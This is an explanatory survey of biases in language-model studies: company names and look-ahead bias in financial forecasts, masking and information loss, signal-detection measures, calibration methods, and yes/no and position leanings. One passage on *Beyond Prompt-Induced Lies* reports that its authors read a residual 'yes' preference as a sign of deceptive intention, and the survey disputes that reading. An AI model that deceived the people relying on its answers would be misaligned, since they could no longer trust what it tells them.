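A company's name can also make a forecast worse. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, distinguish two effects of a name, using the neutral headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow". A model that has learned that the results were poor might label the headline bad news. Glasserman and Lin use the term *look-ahead bias* only for the effect of such specific information about what happened next. A model that has learned only that Google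 generally did well in 2019 might label the headline good news. They call this *distraction*, a term that covers every other way the name changes the answer.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's share price. One set of 129,431 headlines covered companies of all sizes, and another of 181,908 covered large US companies. They simulated a trading strategy that bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news, holding each position for about a day. They then replaced each company's name, and related products such as the Xbox, with "Blahblahblah" and ran the strategy again. The table gives average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

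| Companies | Period | With names | Names replaced | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | Before the cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| All sizes | After the cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Large | Before the cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Large | After the cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Remembering the next day's price movement could only have helped the strategy. Since returns before the cutoff were higher without the names, Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction hurt returns more than look-ahead bias helped them. This comparison shows only the net effect, so both effects could have been large, or look-ahead bias could have been close to zero.

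Their definition of distraction also includes some knowledge of the future. When a headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 called it bad news for Allergan when the company's name was included and good news when it was removed. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later. If the model remembered the collapse, this later information led to the wrong trade.

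The result also depends on how one averages the returns. Glasserman and Lin report how often each combination of right, wrong and neutral answers occurred before the cutoff, and the average return for each. Together, these figures give a higher average return per headline with names than without, at about +13 basis points against −10 for companies of all sizes and about +4 against +3 for large companies. They warn that returns on single headlines are not directly comparable with the strategy's returns, which combine the headlines about each company and count every trading day equally.

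Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, measured how often a company's name changes a sentiment score. Seven models rated about 10,000 passages from Japanese earnings reports on a scale from 1 to 5, once with the name in the instructions and once without. Adding the name changed 33% of GPT-3.5's scores, 18% of GPT-4o's and 12% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's, nearly always by one point.

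Most of the scores that changed went up for GPT-4o (73%) and down for Claude 3 Haiku (84%). A general shift like this may be a reaction to the longer instruction rather than to the particular company, as with the added "memory" line in Tonneau and colleagues' prompts. The comparison may also miss part of the effect, because the passages could still identify the company, as in Nakagawa and colleagues' example, which mentions "The Nissan Group".

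They also checked whether companies whose names raised their scores went on to have higher returns than companies whose names lowered them. Only one of 28 comparisons was significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce, so there is little sign that the score changes helped predict returns.

### Whether masking hides the company

A language model can often recognise a company without seeing its name. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified the company in 70% of them. When they also removed product names, it identified the company in 61%.

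Lopez-Lira and colleagues also masked numbers, places and dates. GPT-4o still recognised every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. In a broader sample, it recognised 66% of the calls from large companies, 41% from medium-sized ones and 31% from small ones. In one case it correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. The masked text mentioned production bottlenecks, a large order for an unnamed place and plans to improve the company's "design centers".

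Shorter masked texts reveal less about which company they describe. GPT-4o identified fewer than 8% of even the largest companies from single masked headlines, but about 56% of the largest when it received at least ten headlines about the same company from the same month.

The results for newer models also depend on the task. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models chose the right company from four candidates for 62% to 74% of masked news items, against a baseline of 28%. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), ten models tried to name the stock from the masked information that a trading agent receives. With five guesses each, the best model succeeded only 10.2% of the time, close to the random baseline. Choosing among four companies is much easier than naming one without any candidates.

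A model may recognise a company without remembering what happened to it, or without using that memory in a forecast. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* reports that restoring the names did not improve the forecasts of the one model tested this way. Look-ahead bias may also remain when a model can't name the company, because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, it could use what it remembers about an industry or a period. For example, a model might not recognise a bank but might recognise that the text comes from early 2008, and predict trouble.

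### A model of lost information

Masking can also remove evidence that a forecast needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, describe two companies that each announce 10,000 layoffs. One is a retailer close to bankruptcy, and the layoffs suggest its problems are getting worse. The other is a profitable technology company that is reorganising, and investors may see the layoffs as good cost control. After masking, both passages read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", so a model has to judge them alike.

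The researchers describe this loss with a simple equation. Let R be the score that a model gives after reading the raw text, such as the risk that a company will get into financial trouble, and let A be its score for the anonymised text. Both are free of look-ahead bias and rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

A = ρR + u.

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two scores, so ρR is the part of the original assessment that remains after masking. The remainder, u, represents the distortion that masking introduces. It varies from document to document and is uncorrelated with R.

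Suppose the raw texts give the retailer a risk score of R = 1 and the technology company R = −1. The masked passages are identical, so both companies get the same score, say A = 0. If ρ is 0.9, then u is −0.9 for the retailer and +0.9 for the technology company. Masking has made the retailer look safer and the technology company riskier.

Wu and colleagues then assume that the outcome Y depends on the raw score:

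Y = μ + βR + ε,

where μ is a constant, β is the strength of the relationship, and ε is the part of the outcome that neither score can predict. Four predictions follow, some of which need further assumptions:

1. The anonymised score predicts less well on its own. Its slope is ρβ instead of β, and it explains only ρ² times as much of the variation in the outcome.
2. When a regression includes both scores, the raw score keeps its slope of β and the anonymised score gets a slope of 0.
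3. If a model remembers outcomes, its scores have a steeper slope before the training cutoff than after it. Without look-ahead bias, the slope is the same in both periods.
4. The anonymised score predicts worst for the documents on which the two scores disagree most.

The assumption about Y rules out harmful distraction, in which company names mislead the model. If this happened, the anonymised score would contain useful information that the raw score lacks, and the second prediction would fail.

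### Credit downgrades after the cutoff

Wu and colleagues tested these predictions on credit ratings, which measure how likely a company is to repay its debts. They used 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade each company within twelve months. The model's training data ends in October 2023, before any of the downgrades, so it could not have memorized them.

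The researchers masked the calls in two ways. The first used a simple program to replace numbers, dates and names with placeholders. The second used a language model to mask the text, and to paraphrase it if a model could still identify the company or the date. GPT-4o-mini named the company in 67% of the calls masked by the program, but in only 9% of those masked by the language model. A stronger model might name the company in more than 9%, because the second method rewrites a text, for up to three rounds, until a model fails to recognise it.

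The table shows how much the chance of a downgrade rose when the score was one standard deviation higher. The estimates compare companies in the same industry and quarter and adjust for nine financial measures. In each of the middle four rows, the simple program kept one category and masked the rest.

| Text given to the model | Increase in downgrade risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 6.1 |
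| Only numbers and dates kept | 5.8 |
| Only names of companies, people and groups kept | 5.8 |
| Only other names kept, such as products and laws | 5.1 |
| Only places kept | 4.9 |
| Everything masked by the simple program | 4.7 |
| Masked by the language model | 4.9 |

The first two predictions held. Both fully masked scores predicted downgrades less well than the raw score, and neither added anything detectable when the regression also included the raw score. The raw and masked scores had a correlation of 0.907, so the equation implies that the slope would fall from 6.1 to about 5.5. The actual drop was somewhat larger, possibly because the scores correlate less closely among companies in the same industry and quarter.

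These results show that masking can lower accuracy when the model has no memory of outcomes to remove. But masking also removed information that was not in the transcript. A company's name lets a model use what it learned before the cutoff, such as the company's debts or its current credit rating, which was not among the nine financial measures. An investor would want a forecast to use that knowledge, but it would be a surface cue in a test of what the call itself reveals.

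Numbers and the names of companies and people mattered most, but they were also the most common items, so keeping them left fewer placeholders in the text. Some of the loss may therefore be due to distribution shift from the placeholders.

Two other models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, showed the same pattern, but the effect of masking varied between tasks. Masking reduced the slope by 20% to 23% for downgrades and by only about 6% when the researchers used the tone of a call to predict the share price reaction. In that task, the masked scores also added some information to the raw ones, contrary to the second prediction.

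### Looking for memory before the cutoff

To test the third prediction, Wu and colleagues added calls from the year before the cutoff. The raw score's slope was 0.5 percentage points lower in that year, but look-ahead bias should have made it higher. The masked scores showed no increase either.

This is weaker evidence against look-ahead bias than it may seem. The margin of error runs from about −3.7 to +2.7 points, so memory could have increased the slope of 6.1 by almost half. Many of the twelve-month forecasts also covered months after the cutoff, so the researchers repeated the test with three-month forecasts. They again found no increase, but that estimate was similarly imprecise.

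For share prices, the slopes were significantly lower before the cutoff, which is inconsistent with the model, with or without look-ahead bias. Wu and colleagues conclude that the relationship between tone and returns probably changed over time, and they treat the test as uninformative for that task.

### The anonymisation gap

The fourth prediction concerns the *anonymisation gap*, which measures how far the two scores for a document disagree:

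gap = | A/ρ − R |.

In the layoffs example, the gap is |0/0.9 − 1| = 1 for the retailer and |0/0.9 + 1| = 1 for the technology company. If distortions are equally likely in either direction and unrelated to the raw score, the masked score's slope at a gap of g is

β / [ρ(1 + g²)].

A gap of 1 therefore halves the slope compared with a gap of 0. In the data, a gap one standard deviation above average reduced the slope by 37% for the simple program and 24% for the language model.

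Researchers can calculate the gap without knowing the outcomes, so they can use it to find documents that masking may have damaged. But the gap can have other causes. For documents from before the cutoff, the raw score may differ because the model memorized the outcome in training. Random variation between two runs of the model would also increase the gap.

### Lost evidence and changed readings

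To find out how masking affected the forecasts, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini assess each call on ten factors that S&P uses, such as liquidity and competitive position. For each factor, the model gave a risk score and quoted the passage that best supported it. They could then distinguish two kinds of change. Sometimes the quoted passage disappeared or a different one replaced it, which they call *evidence displacement*. In other cases the model quoted the same passage but gave it a different score, which they call *interpretive distortion*.

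Masking reduced the number of supported assessments by only about 4%, but it often changed the quotations. For competitive position, 34% of the original assessments kept the same passage under the simple program, and 30% under the language model. Some of these changes may be random, because the researchers do not say how often the quotation would change if the model read the same raw text twice.

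When both versions contained evidence for a factor, the scores were usually higher after masking. The simple program raised several financial factor scores by three to four percentage points. An equal shift in every company's score would not change their ranking, so the damage to the ranking must come from shifts that differed between companies.

Wu and colleagues then averaged the factor scores for each call and calculated how much each kind of change reduced their predictive power. They constructed one version of the average with only the evidence replaced and another with only the readings changed. The loss due to evidence displacement is

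½ × [(raw − evidence replaced) + (readings changed − both changed)],

where each term is the share of the variation in downgrades that a regression on that version explains. The formula averages the loss from replacing the evidence first and from replacing it second. A matching formula gives the loss due to changed readings.

With either masking method, evidence displacement accounted for about 41% of the loss and changed readings for about 59%. The regression explained 22.6% of the variation in downgrades with the raw average and 21.8% with the masked averages, a loss so small that the exact split is probably imprecise. The method also assumes that the model based its score on the passage it quoted, which the model's own account can't establish.

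### Separating the explanations

Engelberg, Manela and colleagues proposed the method of masking and paraphrasing in *Entity Neutering* (2025). As Wu and colleagues explain, they interpret the difference in predictive power between raw and anonymised text as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. But the difference combines at least three effects of masking:

raw − anonymised = memory removed + useful information removed − distraction removed.

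Suppose masking removes memory that adds 2 points of predictive power, useful information that adds 3, and distraction that subtracts 1. The difference is 4 points, which is an upper bound on look-ahead bias but twice its true value. The downgrade study fits this pattern. Its raw slope was still 1.2 to 1.4 points higher after the cutoff, when look-ahead bias must have been zero. This is consistent with the upper bound, but it shows that something other than look-ahead bias can cause most or all of such a difference.

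The upper bound can fail if distraction outweighs the useful information. For large companies before the cutoff, Glasserman and Lin's difference was −3.1 basis points, even though look-ahead bias as they define it can't be negative. The bound can also fail if the model still recognises the masked company, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues found it often does. Memory may then improve both forecasts, and subtracting one from the other hides its effect.

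Glasserman and Lin's results don't necessarily contradict those of Wu and colleagues. Glasserman and Lin used an older model and replaced only company and product names, leaving figures such as profits in place. Wu and colleagues' later study also masked numbers.

When accuracy falls after masking, the model may have lost a shortcut or legitimate evidence. Researchers can separate memory from the other explanations by testing on texts and outcomes from after the model's training cutoff. If masking only removes memory, raw and masked text should predict these outcomes equally well. Raw text should still predict better if masking removes useful information or if the placeholders are unfamiliar to the model, so researchers also need a control such as random masking.

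Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff is less reliable because, as Sarkar and Vafa point out, outcomes may be easier to predict in one period than in the other. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that the sample from after the cutoff is often too small to detect even a large difference.

Another approach is to test a model's memory directly. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* describes asking a model whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given date, without providing any news. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The model could also answer "unknown", so the combined probability of "up" and "down" measures its apparent knowledge of the outcome.

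If memory improves forecasts, the model's reading of the news should predict returns better when this measure is high. According to a discussant's slides, *Discussion*, a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure strengthened the relationship between the model's forecasts and share returns by about 32%. For forecasts of company investment based on earnings calls, the figure was 12%. After the cutoff, the measure had no significant effect, although the forecasts could still predict outcomes.

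Sarkar and Vafa recommend avoiding the problem by using models trained only on text from before the period under study. The choice of training text must not depend on later events either. If it includes only companies that survived, for example, the model may overestimate how well small companies do. Researchers could leave the names and numbers in the text they give such a model, but the models of this kind available in 2024 were much smaller than the leading ones.

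## Measuring a leaning toward one answer

When researchers added company names to prompts, most of the sentiment scores that changed went up for GPT-4o and down for Claude 3 Haiku. To measure a leaning like this, researchers have to separate it from the model's ability to tell the classes apart, because both affect accuracy.

### Sensitivity and criterion

In the first debate example, the leaning model and the balanced model were each right in 70 of 100 debates, but the leaning model answered "for" 86 times and the balanced model 60 times. Two rates from the confusion matrix describe this difference. The *hit rate* is the proportion of "for" answers among debates won by the side for the motion, and the *false-alarm rate* is the same proportion among debates won by the other side.

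Signal detection theory assumes that every case gives the model some amount of evidence, and that these amounts form two bell curves of equal width, one for each true class. The model answers "for" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The *sensitivity index* d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion* c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

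d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell the classes apart. A negative c means it leans toward "for", and a positive c means it leans toward "against".

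| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning model | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.31 | −1.18 |
| Balanced model | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.99 | −0.18 |

The leaning model separates the classes at least as well as the balanced one, although its macro-F1 was lower (0.62 against 0.69). With its threshold at the midpoint, it would be right in about 74% of debates.

A model that always answers "for" has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases in each class. For these debates it gives a c of −2.33 and a d′ of 0.15. The true d′ is 0, and the corrected value differs from it because the two classes differ in size.

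The same formulas apply whenever there are two classes and two answers. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the formulas to whether a model acts when it should.

The measures d′ and c also clarify the results of the cancer trial study, in which three models predicted from a DOI alone whether a trial had succeeded. Windisch does not report either measure, but readers can calculate both from the published sensitivity (the hit rate) and specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate).

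| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.80 | +0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0 |

For GPT-5.2, z(0.76) is 0.71 and z(0.45) is −0.13, so d′ is 0.83 and c is −0.29. GPT-5.2 and Gemini separated successful from failed trials about equally well, but GPT-5.2 leaned toward predicting success and Gemini toward predicting failure. With 250 trials, the margin of error is about 0.33 for d′ and 0.17 for c. The differences in d′ could therefore be due to chance, but the opposite leanings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini are unlikely to be.

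GPT-5.2's four-point lead over Gemini in accuracy came almost entirely from its leaning, because more than half of the trials had succeeded.

### When the answers hide the ability

A model can favour one answer so strongly that its answers reveal almost nothing about what it can distinguish. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot study in which four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages. With every prompt, each of the four models labelled at most 16% of these messages as AI.

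The models also rated their confidence, which makes it possible to rank the messages from most human to most AI-like. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen AI message ranks as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one. It doesn't depend on where the model puts its threshold, and it converts to a sensitivity index:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered "human" nearly every time. Opus could still distinguish human messages from AI ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.7 to 1.8. GPT-5.4-mini tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones, and its AUC ranged across prompts from 0.20 to 0.34, a d′ of −1.2 to −0.6.

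A leaning alone can't produce a negative d′, because it moves the threshold equally for all texts and leaves their order unchanged. A d′ clearly below zero means that the model uses a real difference between the classes but links it to the wrong answer.

Shifting the threshold is sometimes correct. In the main experiment, Laubrock told open models that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Using this information correctly would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77 from the 20% prompt to the 80% prompt. Models with only their initial training shifted by less, and most of the versions trained further as assistants shifted by more. An experiment like this can show whether a model leans further than the stated odds justify, which a value of c alone can't show.

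### Inputs without evidence

Researchers can also measure a leaning by giving the model an input with no content to judge. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied GPT-3, which learned each task from a few labelled examples in its prompt. Reordering the same four film reviews in the prompt could change its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The paper traced this instability to GPT-3's leanings toward labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. After three positive examples and a final negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative.

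Their remedy, *contextual calibration*, puts "N/A" where the review should be. In one prompt GPT-3 gave this input a 61.8% probability of being positive, when an unbiased model would give 50%. The method divides the probability of each class by its probability for the content-free input and picks the class with the largest result:

chosen class = the y with the largest P(y | text) / P(y | "N/A").

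Suppose a real review gets 0.58 for "positive" and 0.42 for "negative". The calibrated scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "negative". Calibration has raised the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

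With two classes, dividing by a fixed pair of probabilities subtracts the same number from every text's log-odds. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that several later methods also only move the threshold, each to a different reference point. For a given prompt, these methods can correct the bias c but not the sensitivity d′, so they would not help a model that ranks the texts in the wrong order.

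Calibration toward 50% also assumes that the classes are equally common. The side for the motion wins 60% of the debates, so a sensible forecaster without a transcript would give "for" a probability of 0.6. Contextual calibration would remove this leaning as if it were a bias.

"N/A" may also not be neutral. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that calibrating the open model GPT-J with "N/A" made it label too many texts positive in sentiment tasks. The model may have treated "N/A" as slightly negative, which would have made the correction too strong. The problem is more obvious when a task compares two texts. Using "N/A" for both makes them identical, and *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that a model then tends to answer that one follows from the other.

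Fei and colleagues also identified a leaning that testing with "N/A" can't detect. When they gave GPT-J random English words and asked whether the text was hateful, it favoured neither answer. When they drew the random words from a collection of tweets, about half of them hateful, the probability of "hate" was 0.95, so the tweets' vocabulary was enough to produce that answer even in a meaningless order.

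Their method, *domain-context calibration*, uses such random texts as the reference. It draws words from the task's own unlabelled texts until it has a text of average length, repeats this M = 20 times and averages the model's probabilities:

P̄(y) = (1/M) Σⱼ P(y | random text j)

chosen class = the y with the largest P(y | text) / P̄(y).

The table gives the average macro-F1 on three sets of tweets with strong leanings of this kind, labelled for hate, irony and offensive language. The prompts contained eight examples.

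| | GPT-J | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Calibrated with "N/A" | 48.4 | 49.8 |
| Calibrated with random words from the tweets | 64.2 | 61.8 |

The method improved macro-F1 by an average of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3 across all the datasets tested. It works well when the classes are about equally common, as in the hate speech data. If 95% of the tweets had been hateful, a 0.95 probability of "hateful" for random words would have been roughly right, and dividing by it would have made the predictions worse.

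Differences in label length cause another leaning, toward shorter labels, because the probability of a longer label is the product of more factors. "Not guilty" may get a lower probability than "guilty" for this reason alone. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adjusting each label's probability for its length before calibrating with content-free inputs.

### A leaning that survives correction

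A rise in accuracy after calibration doesn't reveal how much bias is left. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, therefore measured the bias itself, in ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters and on 279 tasks. One measure uses the model's probabilities:

BiasScore = ½ Σ_y | p̄(y) − 1/|Y| |

Here |Y| is the number of classes, and p̄(y) is the average probability the model gives to class y. The average gives each true class equal weight, so an uneven mix of outcomes in the data doesn't count as bias. A model that gives "yes" 0.55 and "no" 0.45 on average has a BiasScore of 0.05.

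The other measure, the *relative standard deviation* or RSD, uses only the answers:

RSD = √[ (1/|Y|) Σᵢ (accᵢ − acc)² ] / acc

RSD compares the accuracy on each class, accᵢ, with the overall accuracy, acc. The leaning debate model is right in 97% of the debates won by the side for the motion and 30% of the others, so its RSD is 0.49, compared with 0.09 for the balanced model. With two equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer has an RSD of 1.

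BiasScore and RSD can disagree. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for every text has a low BiasScore, but it always answers "yes", so its RSD is as high as that of any other model with a constant answer. RSD, however, counts any difference in accuracy between classes as bias, even if the model has no leaning and one class is just harder to recognise.

With two examples or none in the prompt, models without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) had an average RSD of about 0.9, and instruction-tuned models still had 0.6 or more. Eight examples brought RSD down to about 0.4, and adding more hardly lowered it further. Instruction tuning often raised the BiasScore, which suggests the tuned models became more confident about some classes than others.

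Contextual calibration made the bias of instruction-tuned models worse. Domain-context calibration helped in many cases, but mostly failed for these models when the prompt contained eight or more examples. Reif and Schwartz suspected that "N/A" and random words differ too much from the tidy inputs used in instruction tuning. They instead removed one labelled example at a time from the prompt, had the model predict that example's label, and used the average of these predictions as the reference. With 8 or 16 examples, this gave higher accuracy and lower bias than both earlier methods, though considerable bias remained.

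The tested models date from 2023, and far stronger ones have replaced them. The figures are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the measures don't depend on the model.

### Asking the reversed question

Some models favour the word "yes" or "no" itself. To detect this, one can ask about the same text twice with the meaning of "yes" reversed, for example "Did the side for the motion win?" and "Did the side against the motion win?" Suppose the evidence contributes e to the log-odds that the side for the motion won, and a preference for the word "yes" adds b whatever the question. Then

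log-odds of "yes" to the first question = e + b

log-odds of "yes" to the reversed question = −e + b.

The evidence e is half the difference between the two log-odds, and the preference b is half their sum. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 for the first question and 0.60 for the second, the log-odds are 1.10 and 0.41, so e is 0.35 and b is 0.75. The two "yes" answers contradict each other, but removing b gives a corrected probability of 59% for the side supporting the motion.

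Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, used a similar correction on puzzles about whether one person can contact another through a chain of acquaintances. They wanted to know whether models find it easier to confirm an intact chain than to notice a broken one. If s is this difference and o the preference for "yes", the original and reversed questions give two ratios:

R₁ = P("yes" | intact) / P("no" | broken) ∝ s × o

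R₂ = P("no" | intact, reversed) / P("yes" | broken, reversed) ∝ s / o

Multiplying the ratios cancels o, so √(R₁R₂) ∝ s. For example, if R₁ = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 and R₂ = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, then √(R₁R₂) = √2.25 = 1.5. The model is therefore better at intact chains by a factor of 1.5, and its preference for "yes" accounts for the remaining factor of 2 in R₁.

The cancellation is only approximate, because a preference can't double a probability that is already 0.9. The log-odds version avoids this problem. Wu, Du and colleagues interpret what remains after the correction as a sign of deceptive intention, but a model that often overlooks a missing link would produce the same result.

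Reversed questions can also change a study's conclusion. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models differently worded questions about legal texts. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void", and other versions asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" For English texts, Braun concluded that models lean toward "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

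This conclusion is based on comparing the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral version. But "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394, so if it had been consistent, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question 2,129 times. It did so only 1,476 times, and the other four models also answered "no" less often than they would have if they had been consistent.

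A model with no preference for either word should answer "yes" to exactly one of the two opposite questions, so its average share of "yes" should be 50%. Braun's published counts give these shares for the English texts:

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
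| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure, four of the models leaned toward "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. Part of what Braun observed may be a leaning in the neutral question, which named the first option first. Another weakness is that the averages assume the models understood "disagree" as well as "agree".

### Yes and no in newer models

Trouble with the reversed wording is a serious problem in practice. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short inferences about likelihood. One valid inference goes from "Savir must be at the party" to "it is probable that Savir will be at the party". An invalid one goes from "might" to "probably". The researchers asked plain questions, such as "Is it true that...?", and negated ones, such as "Is it false that...?"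 They defined

bias = Acc("yes") − Acc("no"),

where each term is the accuracy on questions with that correct answer, averaged over plain and negated questions. A constant "yes" scores +1 and a constant "no" scores −1. The last column below repeats the calculation with only the plain questions.

| Model | Accuracy when "yes" is right | Accuracy when "no" is right | Bias | Bias on plain questions |
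|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.64 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.82 | −0.25 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.46 | 0.80 | −0.34 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 | 0.87 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.94 | 0.10 | +0.84 | +0.97 |

Hasan and colleagues also report the lower of the two accuracies, which they call the *floor*. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 0.5. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, and the models might do better with it on.

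The tiny Qwen model almost always answered "yes". Among the larger models, Opus 4.7 and Gemma showed no leaning on plain questions, and their apparent preference for "no" came from the negated ones. Sonnet's leaning toward "yes" was stronger on plain questions, where it accepted about a third of the invalid inferences. That could be a preference for "yes" or a failure to recognise those fallacies.

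Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the negation. Opus 4.7 was right 78% of the time on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 21% of the time on equivalent questions with "not correct" or "not valid". It answered "yes" to 10% of the first group and 66% of the second. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites agreement, so "yes" may be a reasonable answer to what a person would mean by the question. Naming the other outcome, as in the debate example, is therefore a safer way to reverse a question than adding "not".

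### Favouring a position

Models can also favour an answer because of where it appears. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), Phi-3-mini, a small model, is asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. The options are heat, light, solar and electrical, and the model chooses A, the first option, in all four orders tested. In the three orders where "heat" is not first, the model gives it probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and gives the first option 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68.

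Averaging the probabilities over the four orders makes "heat" the clear winner, because it does well in every position and each rival does well only when listed first. Counting the final answers instead would give each option one vote. When only the answers are visible, changing the order still exposes the bias but may not show what the model would have chosen without that bias.

A position habit can look like knowledge. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* also reports a test of 8,128 Ukrainian legal exam questions, in which models saw only the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B was right 29.2% of the time, clearly above the 25% expected by chance. But it answered A for 92% of the questions, and A was right for 29% of them. A model's habit alone would earn

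Σⱼ (share of answers at position j) × (share of right answers at position j),

which is 28.7% for Llama. GPT-5.6 spread its answers almost evenly, so its habit would earn 25.0%, yet it was right 51.5% of the time.

The same study then placed the right answer in each of the four positions in turn for 400 of the questions. A model that ignores what the options say is right at a position as often as it picks that position, so its four accuracies must add up to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a strong position bias, choosing the last position 45% of the time and the first 8% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 12% with the right answer first to 65% with it last, but its four accuracies added up to 1.43, so it was also using the content. GPT-5.6 had little position bias, and its accuracies added up to 2.01.

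These habits appeared when the models had little information, and they may disappear when the answer is clear. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of 1,037 law school admission questions changed GPT-5's accuracy from 98.8% to 98.7%. When a model is almost always right, a leaning can affect few of its answers. Small models changed their answers on 25% to 30% of questions, but the changes helped about as often as they hurt, which suggests random variation.

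A model's leaning toward one position can vary with the subject, even when there is no right answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) offers policy choices in random order. In its arms control scenarios, a GPT model chose the second of two options 62% of the time and a Claude model 55%. In its scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons, both models chose each position almost exactly half the time.

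Language models that judge which of two responses is better used to have a strong position bias, meaning that the order of the responses affected their verdicts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured this bias as the share of verdicts that changed when they swapped the responses, minus the share that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both judges from 2024. It was at most 6 points for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But it reached 24 points for *typed decision models*, a new kind that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. Asking these models in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the bias but doubles the cost.

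*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports much higher figures for other models. Four judges chose the better of two summaries, with each pair shown in both orders, and they picked the same position both times for 24% to 53% of the pairs. However, this measure doesn't subtract random changes, so a judge that chose by tossing a coin would score 50%. To tell a leaning from indecision, one also has to know whether the judge picked the first position more often than the second.

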